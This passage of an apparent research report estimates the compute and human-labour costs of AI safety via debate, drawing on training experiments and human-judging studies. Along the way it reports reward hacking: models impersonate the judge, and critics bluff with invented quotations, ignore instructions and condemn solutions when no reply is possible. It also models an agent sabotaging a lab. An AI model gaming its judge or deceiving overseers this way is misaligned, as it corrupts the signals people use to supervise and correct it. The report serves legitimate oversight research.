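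With no critic, choosing more aggressively made the selected answers less accurate on the coding and proof questions, because it favoured answers that fooled the judge. Adding a critic reduced the problem. A rebuttal improved accuracy further in coding and logic but lowered it in formal proof. Gould and colleagues also compared debate with simply giving the proposer more reasoning tokens, as many as the longest exchange used. Debate did better on the coding and logic questions, but the extra reasoning did better on formal proofs.

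So a rebuttal was sometimes worth the extra compute here, although it had added nothing in the work by Elasky and colleagues. The difference may come from the pressure on the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge one answer per question, while Gould and colleagues searched 50 answers for the one the judge liked best. Training applies the second kind of pressure, and Kenton and colleagues found that a further round helped a weaker judge during training. These three results don't settle the matter, since Gould and colleagues used few questions and their judge answered with a single word.

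The experiment required about 52,500 calls to the debater model for each question, which cost about $500, while judging cost about $3. Around 95% of the calls were rebuttals, because the number of calls multiplies at every turn. A fourth turn with 20 samples would need about a million more calls, which would cost roughly $10,000 per question at the same price per call. These costs cover exploring the whole tree of possible debates. A single debate follows one path through the tree, so an answer, a critique and a rebuttal would take three calls and cost about three cents.

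To save money, Gould and colleagues turned off the debaters' private reasoning, the largest item in the worked example. The critic then had to search for errors in public. It often announced several faults and retracted them before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious of the critic. Some private reasoning is probably worth paying for, but nobody in these studies measured how much.

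The theoretical case for debate relies on many more turns than any of these experiments used. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that the PSPACE result lets the number of rounds grow with the size of the problem. In the prime-counting debate, a range up to a number with 1,000 binary digits would take about 1,000 halvings and 2,000 speeches. At the worked example's lengths and prices, writing the speeches would cost about $126. Rereading earlier speeches would cost about $1,200 without caching, or $120 with the assumed discount.

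Rereading is unnecessary in that debate because each speech depends only on the latest disputed range. Passing along only the current dispute would save nearly all of the $1,200. This would work less well for a dispute in which an early admission matters later, since someone would have to keep the earlier speeches or a reliable summary of them. The experiments found that rebuttals add little, but their problems were short enough to settle in a few speeches, so a developer cannot use that finding to estimate how many turns a large research project or a long program would need.

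### Debaters who can change their minds

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with a cooperative alternative called disagreement resolution. They collected 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions in which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, each model read the other's argument, identified the main point they disagreed on, and could switch sides. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. A much weaker model gave the final answer.

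The judge was right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after double consultancy and 49.2% after debate, which is about what it would get by guessing between the two answers. In double consultancy, the judge read five rounds of argument from each model, and the models did not interact. The weak judges averaged 19.6% with no help, so even the debates gave them useful information, but mostly by narrowing the choice to two options.

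Disagreement resolution should also cost less. Jiang and colleagues don't report a cost per question, but they limit each debate response to 800 tokens. At listed prices, writing ten responses, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude Sonnet 4, would cost at most about 10 cents. With the cheaper pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the maximum would be about one cent. In disagreement resolution, that pair often agreed after the first exchange, so the debate took two messages instead of ten. GPT-4o and Claude took longer to agree.

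The saving comes from giving up part of the check. When the two models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, including those where both were wrong. The accuracy came almost entirely from the stronger models. Always choosing the more accurate model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly better than the whole procedure. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honestly seeking the truth. A developer uses debate because that assumption might be false, and two dishonest models could simply agree.

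The judge's ability mattered here too. Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most, by 6.3 points on average. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate, probably because they could follow the conflicting arguments. Jiang and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues used different protocols, but in both studies debate was a poor use of compute when the judge could not benefit from it.

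### More than two debaters

The proof by Irving and colleagues needs only two debaters. If the critic always chooses the most damaging objection, a second critic with the same goal adds nothing. Real critics miss things, so extra ones might help. If each critic independently has a 50% chance of finding a real flaw, at least one of five critics will find it 97% of the time. But if each critic also has a 10% chance of making a convincing false objection to a correct answer, five critics will produce at least one such objection 41% of the time. Copies of the same model also tend to miss the same flaws, so the real benefit would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

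In the worked example, five separate critiques of one answer, each with its own eight verdicts, would cost about 43 cents, while a single debate with five speeches would cost 42 cents. The separate critiques would be faster because the critics could work at the same time, but no critic could respond to a rebuttal.

A follow-up analysis posted under the Arcadia Alignment study found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy substantially. Using the same number of samples to find the single most damaging critique helped little, except in coding when there was also a rebuttal. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad critique, including a convincing false one. A developer who can afford five critiques would probably do better to average the judge's scores across them than to keep only the harshest critique.

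Adding a debater with a different answer could help when the first two are both wrong. Jiang and colleagues excluded this case by selecting questions where one model was right. The closest test is the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, in which adding a second consultant did not help the judge. An extra answer gives the judge more to evaluate but may not show it what is wrong with the existing answers.

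Researchers also use "debate" for a discussion in which several models exchange opinions and then vote. There is no separate judge and no reward for exposing another model's mistake. This kind of debate can also use more compute than a judged one. If *m* models each write an opinion and then revise it *r* times, they write *m*(*r* + 1) messages. If they reread the whole discussion before each revision, they read *m*²*r*(*r* + 1)/2 messages. Three models making five revisions would therefore write 18 messages and read 135.

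*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested such discussions with small models that checked answers against a known solution. Three models gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority verdict was final. Discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time. Three models voting without discussion beat it by only 0.06 percentage points and used roughly three times the compute.

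These results are weak evidence about judged debate. The models could already see the correct solution, and a majority vote can overrule the one model that has found a real error, whereas in a judged debate that model can win alone if the judge can check the error.

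## What it costs to train a model by debate

A training run uses compute to hold many thousands of debates and to turn their verdicts into updates, which have to keep two opposed players improving together. The most detailed evidence comes from the Google DeepMind experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026.

### The DeepMind experiment

The model being trained was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a single number. Half of the problems were used for training and the rest were held out for measurement. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The model started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model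 was supervising a stronger one.

The team trained the model with debate, with RLAIF as a baseline, and with a verifiable reward to get an approximate ceiling on performance. In the debate and RLAIF runs, the team used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

Debate's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for RLAIF, closing about 45% of the gap to the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues ran RLAIF three times, debate four times and the verifiable reward once. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. Two points is a small gain for a more expensive method. Debate's results after the peak are a better reason to use it.

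### What happened to the cheaper run

The team tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts that carry no information. If *TP* and *TN* count the right and wrong answers that the judge classifies correctly, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects, then

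MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones scores 0.61. If the model then learns a style the judge likes, the judge might accept 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The model's average reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.93, while the judge's score would fall to 0.33.

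In the RLAIF run, about 90% of the model's solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all of them did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, so judging took less compute as it got worse.

One of the published examples is a problem about a secretary who types nine letters, always taking the top one from a pile. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model counted the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile and got 128, wrongly assuming that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch. Its solution included imagined approval from the critic and the judge. The judge accepted the answer, but the correct total is 704, because letter 9 might already be typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon.

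The judge's score held up for much longer in the debate run. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed at that level.

A developer using RLAIF to train a model to summarise long documents has no known answers to check against, so it would need people to grade samples from successive versions to find the point where accuracy peaks. Estimating an accuracy near 74% to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,850 graded answers per version, while estimating it to within five points takes about 300. The developer could therefore notice a collapse fairly cheaply but would struggle to find the best version. If it misses that version, the RLAIF run can easily produce the worse model, even though it is cheaper.

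Training on fewer problems makes this harder. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of the problems, the same changes happened faster and the model did worse on held-out questions. They think this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

### Where the extra cost comes from

To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. When two players learn at once, each is adapting to an opponent who is also changing, and large updates can make them overshoot.

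Half of each batch trained the solver and the other half trained the critic, so the solver learned from about half as many attempts per step. With smaller steps and fewer attempts, debate took more steps than RLAIF to reach its peak.

The two roles shared one set of parameters, so learning to criticise may have interfered with learning to solve. Separate parameters would avoid this but double the memory needed. Debate also makes the training code more complex and the training harder to get right.

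The sampling method adds another cost. For each problem, the program picks one turn of the debate at random. It plays the debate once up to that turn, writes several alternative versions of the turn, and plays each version through to a verdict. Only those alternative versions contribute to the update. If a debate has *k* turns and the program writes *n* alternatives, the average number of responses it writes per problem is

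*n*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* − 1)/2.

Kenton and colleagues do not state their *n*. Taking *n* = 8 as an illustration gives:

| Protocol | Responses written per problem | First answers that train the solver | Responses written per such answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone, as in RLAIF | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Answer and critique | 12.5 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | 17 | 2.7 | 6.4 |

The last column grows roughly as *k*(*k* + 1)/2, or with the square of the number of turns. Most of the compute for a response goes to private reasoning, which critiques and rebuttals also need, so the number of responses is a fair approximation of the compute used.

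### Why there is no single overhead figure

Kenton and colleagues do not report step counts in the paper or its appendices, and they give the timing of events only as percentages of a run. We therefore cannot test whether the fourfold cut in learning rate and the halved batch size mean that debate costs eight times as much.

Multiplying the factors would be unsound anyway. A learning rate four times smaller doesn't necessarily require four times as many steps, because the best rate for one player may be too high for two. Halving the solver's share of the batch makes each update noisier but doesn't halve what the model learns from it. Practice at finding errors might also help the model avoid them, or might just as well hinder it. The extra steps result largely from the first two changes, so including them as a third factor would count the same compute twice.

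Doubling the memory would require more chips but not necessarily a longer run, and only a design that the team did not use would need it. A developer might avoid most of the extra memory by giving each role a small set of additional parameters on top of a shared model, although this experiment did not try that. The engineering time is a one-time expense because engineers can reuse the code.

The two runs also peak at different accuracies, so time to peak compares how long RLAIF took to reach 72.6% with how long debate took to reach 74.7%. A developer who wanted 74% accuracy would not have reached it with RLAIF in this experiment, however long the run.

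Still, the range matters for the budget. A pessimistic developer might assume four times as many solver attempts and 3.1 responses per attempt, or about 12.5 times as much generated text as the baseline. In the earlier illustration based on Anthropic's 2025 spending, tripling the affected part of training added about 6% to the compute bill, and multiplying it by 12.5 would add about 35%. The published results are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

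### Keeping the critic in check

In their post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues add that accuracy collapsed in the early runs where they did not limit the critic's word count. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

They enforced the cap by stating a word limit in the prompt and subtracting a penalty proportional to the excess. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic's writing became more aggressive, with bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The limit applied only to the visible critique, so it saved very little compute. It may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors, which could take more than 150 words.

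Finding a workable limit adds to the cost of training. Kenton and colleagues expect a debate to end in judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players, and say that balancing the game takes some care and iteration. Each failed setting uses up all or part of a training run. A developer would probably have to tune the limit again for a new judge or kind of task, and without known answers it would be harder to tell which setting had worked.

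At release, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and drops the critic's role, so Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies as long as the solver improves. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to ignore this instruction and rarely confirmed them by late in training.

Half of the batch thus trains a skill that the developer discards, which a critic that does not learn might avoid. In preliminary runs, critics with fixed parameters did no better than RLAIF and sometimes worse, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. In the sampling experiment by Gould and colleagues, however, optimising the critic added little accuracy, which suggests that a fixed critic might be enough. If it were, the whole batch could train the solver and the learning rate might not need to fall so far, so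 this is one of the more valuable open questions about cost.

A less drastic option is to give the critic a smaller share of the batch once it stops improving. The team tested each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, and found that the solver improved for about the first 40% of training but the critic for only about the first 25%. The risk of cutting the critic's share is that the solver would find tricks the critic couldn't counter.

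More training for the critic may not help much. In a separate test, the team froze the solver and rewarded the critic using known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

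Two cheaper methods without a critic also failed to stop reward hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than in the baseline. Making the model write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

### A weaker judge needs another turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. It could no longer work through most problems itself and had to rely on what the debaters wrote. With this judge, RLAIF failed quickly, a critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal helped more. Three-turn debate with this judge nearly matched the accuracy of two-turn debate with the normal judge, for which a rebuttal had given no advantage.

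The transcripts suggest that the rebuttal helped because it let the solver expose the critic's bluffs. Against the weak judge, the critic relied on bluffs such as invented quotations or false claims that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. In one published example, the critic cast vague doubt on a correct piece of calculus, the solver pointed out that the derivative was standard, and the judge ruled correctly. The rebuttals became shouty and accusatory as training went on, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making the arguments easier to read.

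For a developer with a choice, a better judge is a better use of money than a rebuttal. In the earlier worked example, the judge accounted for about 3% of the cost of an exchange. With eight alternatives per turn, adding a rebuttal raises the number of responses per problem from 12.5 to 17 (36%) and leaves a smaller share of them to train first answers. But a developer supervising a very capable model may have no better judge that it trusts, and would then have to pay for the extra turn.

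A model that starts out trying to deceive also needs more training, though the experiment tested only a mild case of this. When the team told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, training overrode the instruction in both methods, and accuracy reached about the same peak as without it. With the weak judge and no critic, the solver took about 20% of the run to learn to ignore the prompt. A model with a deeply learned tendency to deceive could take much longer, or might never lose it.

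### Two other training experiments

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues got a less reassuring result in 2026. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with a much smaller Llama model as judge. Debate raised accuracy more than training against the judge alone, but less than training with a verifiable reward.

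But in the version with four turns, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce everything in strong language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then condemn it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Accuracy kept rising anyway, presumably because the judge was still somewhat more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one.

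Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the Qwen model already being able to solve most of the questions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Critiques could also be 768 tokens long, several times the 150 words that DeepMind allowed, which may have left more room for bluster. The plots also come from a single run of each method. In both experiments, critics exploited judges when they could, and accuracy could still improve. The results differ on whether the exploitation can be contained, and the most likely reason is DeepMind's word limit.

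Wells and colleagues also published their training costs, which DeepMind did not. Each step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, for a total of 512 debates. Reading and writing text and updating the model cost about $2.50 per step, and more than half of that was for the updates. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, and running four configurations three times each would cost $3,000. Their first estimate was about ten times too low because it did not account for running eight debates per question.

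Each of their longer debates has six passages, counting private reasoning, and a model that only proposed solutions would write two of them. At the same prices and lengths, a training step without a critic would cost about a quarter as much. This estimates debate's overhead more directly than anything in the DeepMind paper, but it covers only the cost per step, leaves out the judge, and assumes very short private reasoning.

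The earlier experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether better debaters helped the judge. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, argued for assigned answers to questions about a short story, which the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. Because each debater had to defend the answer it was given, the experiment could not show whether training improved the model's own answers.

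Training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, whereas an earlier attempt in 2023 found no significant gain. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement. The debaters learned to quote the story more, while the unopposed model quoted it less and repeated itself. Rebuttals seemed to contribute little. Across the trained versions, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two arguments written independently for opposite answers. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, did as well as two-turn ones.

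Arnesen and colleagues kept the cost down by training only a small set of added parameters. Their sampling method suited short debates because it generated two versions of a speech at each turn and continued the debate from both. A debate of *T* turns therefore gave 2^*T* − 1 pairs of speeches to compare, which is three pairs for two turns but would be 1,023 for ten, all about the same question. A developer training on long debates would have to sample only a few branches, as DeepMind's method does.

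### Paying again after release

Buhl and colleagues recommend continuing debate training after release, which adds a running cost to the initial training cost. They imagine an AI research agent inside a company, working for about 12 hours at a time in a sealed data centre. Debaters would argue over every answer the agent gave and every action it took, and the developer would use the results to retrain the model every *k* steps.

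Their argument applies to settings where a few errors do little damage. If ρ is the greatest loss that any one decision can cause and *T* is the number of decisions, then with a perfect training signal the total loss relative to an aligned system grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Doubling the interval between updates doubles the bound, and would save little compute if the developer still trained on every debate.

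A developer might try to save money by debating only a fraction *f* of its traffic. At the lengths and prices in the earlier worked example, serving one answer costs 7.6 cents, and adding a critique and eight verdicts costs another 7.1 cents. Suppose training on a token costs 1.2 times as much as writing it, the ratio in the prices Wells and colleagues paid. Updating the model on the answer and the critique then adds 19.4 cents. Each debated answer therefore costs an extra 26.5 cents, about three and a half times the cost of serving it.

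Buhl and colleagues also suppose that serious sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*. If the debate exposes every bad action that it covers, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *f*)^*Z*. With *Z* = 20:

| Share of traffic debated | Increase in the cost of serving | Chance that 20 bad actions all escape debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
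| 100% | 349% | 0% |

Debating 1% of traffic is affordable but offers almost no protection in this example. Real debates would miss some errors, so the true chances of escape would be higher. Gooen's proposal to reserve costly checks for the riskiest actions would help.

This cost grows with use, unlike a one-off training cost. A 35% increase in Anthropic's 2025 inference spending of $2.7 billion would be about $0.9 billion a year, or about $9 billion if inference grew tenfold.

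The size of the tax again depends on the baseline. If a rival also kept training on 10% of its traffic, but by RLAIF, it would pay for verdicts and updates too, and the debating developer's costs would be about 19% higher than the rival's instead of 35%. A developer who only wanted to catch bad answers could skip the updates and pay about 9% more for the same 10%. For systems that might be misaligned, Kenton and colleagues suggest something similar, training the model by debate first and then running occasional full debates in use. Those later debates would detect problems without correcting the model, so they would not replace the retraining on which the safety argument depends.

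Checking finished research papers would cost more still. Buhl and colleagues propose training a separate checking version of the model on each paper until it stops improving, then debating the paper *n* times and accepting it only if every debate finds it sound. The debates would cost little, but the training could be expensive because every paper would need its own run and evidence that the checker was not deliberately underperforming. One way to get that evidence is to keep training one debater against a frozen opponent and see whether the opponent's reward drops, which requires more training. Each 12-hour session would replace one to two weeks of human research, so a company might still pay for the training. The expense would be much harder to justify for a chatbot answer that costs a few cents.

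## How much human judging time debate needs

Nearly all the costs so far have been for compute, because an AI model judged the debates in the training experiments. The original proposal had people judge them. The time this would take depends on how many debates people judge and how long they spend on each.

### A person for every debate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 51 people with opposing views on COVID-19 judged three-round debates. They took about 11 minutes per task. The survey used to select them paid about $16 an hour.

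Suppose a training run contains a million debates and one person judges each. At 11 minutes a debate, judging takes about 183,000 hours, or a year's work for 92 people, and costs $2.9 million at $16 an hour. Kenton and colleagues took eight verdicts on each exchange from their AI judge. Eight human verdicts on each debate would cost $23 million.

Compute is much cheaper than human judging. At the lengths and prices in the earlier worked example, a million exchanges of an answer and a critique cost about $147,000, including about $4,000 for eight million verdicts from the AI judge. One human verdict on each exchange would cost 20 times as much as the exchange.

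The gap is wider for small models. The 100-step run by Wells and colleagues involved 51,200 debates and cost about $250. Having people judge those debates would take about 9,400 hours and cost $150,000. Human judging would also slow the run, because the model can't update until all 512 debates in a step have been judged. With 100 people judging at once, each step would take about an hour, and the whole run would take two and a half working weeks.

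Eleven minutes of judging time per debate is in the middle of the available estimates. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, ran a pilot in which the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments and another 56 seconds on the replies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, collected 6,476 human judgments in over a thousand hours, so each took at least nine minutes on average. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a session of about 15 minutes with one main debate, which paid participants $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict.

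| Source | What people did | Minutes per judgment | Hours for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Read two short rounds of argument | 2 | 36,000 |
| Khan and colleagues | Read or took part in exchanges, usually of up to 900 words | at least 9 | at least 154,000 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Read three rounds | 11 | 183,000 |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Read one main debate, with a practice round and questionnaires | 15 | 250,000 |

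The lowest figure comes from a format in which debate did not make the judges significantly more accurate. The highest includes tasks that a regular judge would not repeat for every debate. Reading accounts for only part of the times in between. At 400 words a minute, the fastest reading speed the 2026 experiment accepted, a 900-word transcript takes just over two minutes. Most of the nine minutes in the work by Khan and colleagues probably went on rereading, weighing quotations and explaining the verdict.

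These rates are also for members of the public and trained annotators. If debates about software needed professional programmers at, say, $100 an hour, a million judgments would cost $18 million.

### Judging a sample

A developer can have people judge some of the debates and train a model to predict their verdicts on the rest, as Hubinger suggested. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) proposes that skilled judges without expertise in the subject first judge debates on a wide range of questions, with regular feedback. Their verdicts would train an AI judge, which would then reward the debaters as they practised against each other. People would keep judging new debates throughout, because the debaters would improve and might learn to exploit the AI judge.

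The cost falls in proportion to the share that people judge. For a million debates at 11 minutes each:

| Share judged by people | Judgments | Hours | Pay at $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 183,000 | $2.9 million |
| 10% | 100,000 | 18,300 | $293,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,830 | $29,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 183 | $2,930 |

At 1%, one person could do the judging in a year, and it would cost less than the compute for the debates.

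The hours in the table don't include the work of finding and training judges. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They then spent five weeks on trial batches, collecting 2,362 judgments before the 953 in the final test. Michael and colleagues needed almost a year to get from pilot debates to final results.

Judges also have to not know the answer beforehand, or their verdicts would reflect prior knowledge instead of what the debate taught them. Michael and colleagues used questions about short stories and let each person judge only one question per story. Someone who judges debates in one field for months will learn the field, so a developer would need a steady supply of unfamiliar questions or new judges. Michael and colleagues expect this to be hard outside reading comprehension.

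### One check per debate, in theory

A developer could also reduce the time each judgment takes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read, from the original input or the transcript, to decide a debate correctly. The judge can choose each bit based on the ones already read. A protocol counts only if the honest debater can win whatever the opponent does.

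Their main technique is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other challenges a single step. Suppose a computer can answer a yes-or-no question in *s* elementary steps, called gates, each of which combines two bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice argues that the final result is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the result of every gate.
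2. Bob names one gate whose result, he alleges, does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he names that one.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the three bits that Alice's record gives for the gate's result and its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the result breaks the gate's rule, or if he has named the final gate and its result is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

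Suppose the input bits are 1, 1 and 0. The first gate takes the AND of the first two bits, which is 1, and the second takes the OR of that result and the third bit, which is also 1. Alice needs the final value to be 0. If she writes 1 for the first gate and 0 for the second, the second value breaks the OR rule. If she writes 0 for both, the second value is consistent, but the first breaks the AND rule. Whenever the true answer is 1, any record that ends in 0 contains a mistake that Bob can name, whereas if the true answer is 0, Alice can write an honest record with no mistakes for him to find.

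The judge therefore reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

The judge reads about 23 bits for a million steps and about 43 bits for a trillion, although Alice's record is a million times longer in the second case.

The technique also works when the judge would normally have to run a long program to reach a verdict. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the judge's program as it evaluates that debate, and Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge can decide essentially every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate can settle with perfect play, by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

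One estimate is that the judge needs around 20 queries in practice for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is somewhat optimistic because the bound depends on the length of the judge's program. If the number of steps in the program is the cube of the input's length, the bound is 63 bits, still a tiny fraction of the input.

If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ *n* reads under any protocol. This is because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all the values those bits could take. Letting the judge choose positions at random saves at most about three reads.

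### What the count leaves out

Debate query complexity measures only how much the judge reads. Even if Alice needed one token per gate, her record would cost $15 for a million steps at the worked example's price of $15 per million output tokens. For a trillion steps it would cost $15 million, and Bob would pay another $3 million to read it. Going from a million steps to a trillion therefore adds 20 bits to the judge's reading and about $18 million to the debaters' costs.

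Another protocol in the same work shortens the record but gives the judge more to read. The debaters start at the final gate and trace a path back towards the input. Alice chooses the branch at each AND gate and Bob at each OR gate, and the judge reads the path and the input bit where it ends. If a circuit has a million gates but no path through it is longer than 100, the debaters write 100 bits instead of a million, and the judge reads 101 bits instead of 23. Both debaters still need to know enough about the computation to choose the right branches.

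The count is also for one debate. Even if each debate in a training run needed only a one-minute check by a person, a million debates would take about 16,700 hours to judge, so people would still have to judge only a sample.

A check could take much longer than a minute. Twenty-three bits is about three characters of ordinary text, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a person would need. The judge in the theorem compares three bits with a rule that everybody knows, but an expert judging a debate about a medical study could spend an afternoon on a single disputed step, such as whether the control group was suitable.

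The judge's errors matter more when a single step decides the debate. Suppose a person judges 99.99% of steps correctly. In a record of a million steps, they would still misjudge about 100. Even if Alice's record is honest, Bob can win by naming one of those steps, provided he can predict the judge's mistakes. A low average error rate therefore doesn't protect against a critic trained to find those steps.

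Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these problems as open questions. Their theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they do not know whether the logarithmic count still holds when debaters have realistic limits and may not know the judge's program. A debater with such limits could face an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find. They also ask about opaque judges, because Alice can write out the steps of a known program, but nobody can do this for a person's judgment, or usefully for a large language model. Other open questions are what happens to the count when a decision depends on human values, and whether debates between real language models show the same efficiency.

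### How well people judge

The human judges in these studies read the whole transcript, so the results show how well people judge with the more time-consuming method. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. In the debates, two of them read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. In the consultancy condition, one person argued alone for an answer that was wrong half the time.

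Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies, and the two debaters together revealed only about 3.5% of the story. Judges could check facts directly against quotations from the story, which isn't always possible in other subjects.

Michael and colleagues also measured whether a debate was worth the judge's time. The judge gave a probability *p* to the correct answer and chose how many times, *t*, to continue, and the score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, −1.24 in consultancies with people and −1.20 in debates between copies of GPT-4, so only the debates between people beat that baseline. Judges were right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates but could still average below −1 because the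 rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

The judges also sometimes tried to save time by stopping debates too early. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

By 2024, AI debaters were more useful. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo argue both sides of the same kind of question for three rounds. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds did not improve accuracy, so a developer could skip that step to save judging time.

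Extra judging time helped more when it went to additional judges. Combining up to eight people's verdicts on a question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, but took several times as much judging time. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence took less time, and left 65% of the questions with an accuracy of 94%. Counting the time spent on the discarded verdicts, each usable verdict took about 14 minutes instead of 9.

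The newest evidence comes from questions where judges may start with a wrong belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 participants in total. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, for example about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

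Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Pay in the main debate experiment averaged £16.93 an hour.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is poor. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way. Much of the gain came from people who had started with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. These debates had shorter transcripts than the story experiments and lacked the checkable quotations that judges had there.

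Combining verdicts helped here too. When Carro and colleagues formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A group discussion of 3 to 10 minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A developer with more human time should therefore use it for independent verdicts, which people can also give in parallel.

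### How people review when they are short of time

People at work have other things to do, unlike paid participants in an experiment, who have one task and a researcher checking their attention. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised AI coding agents.

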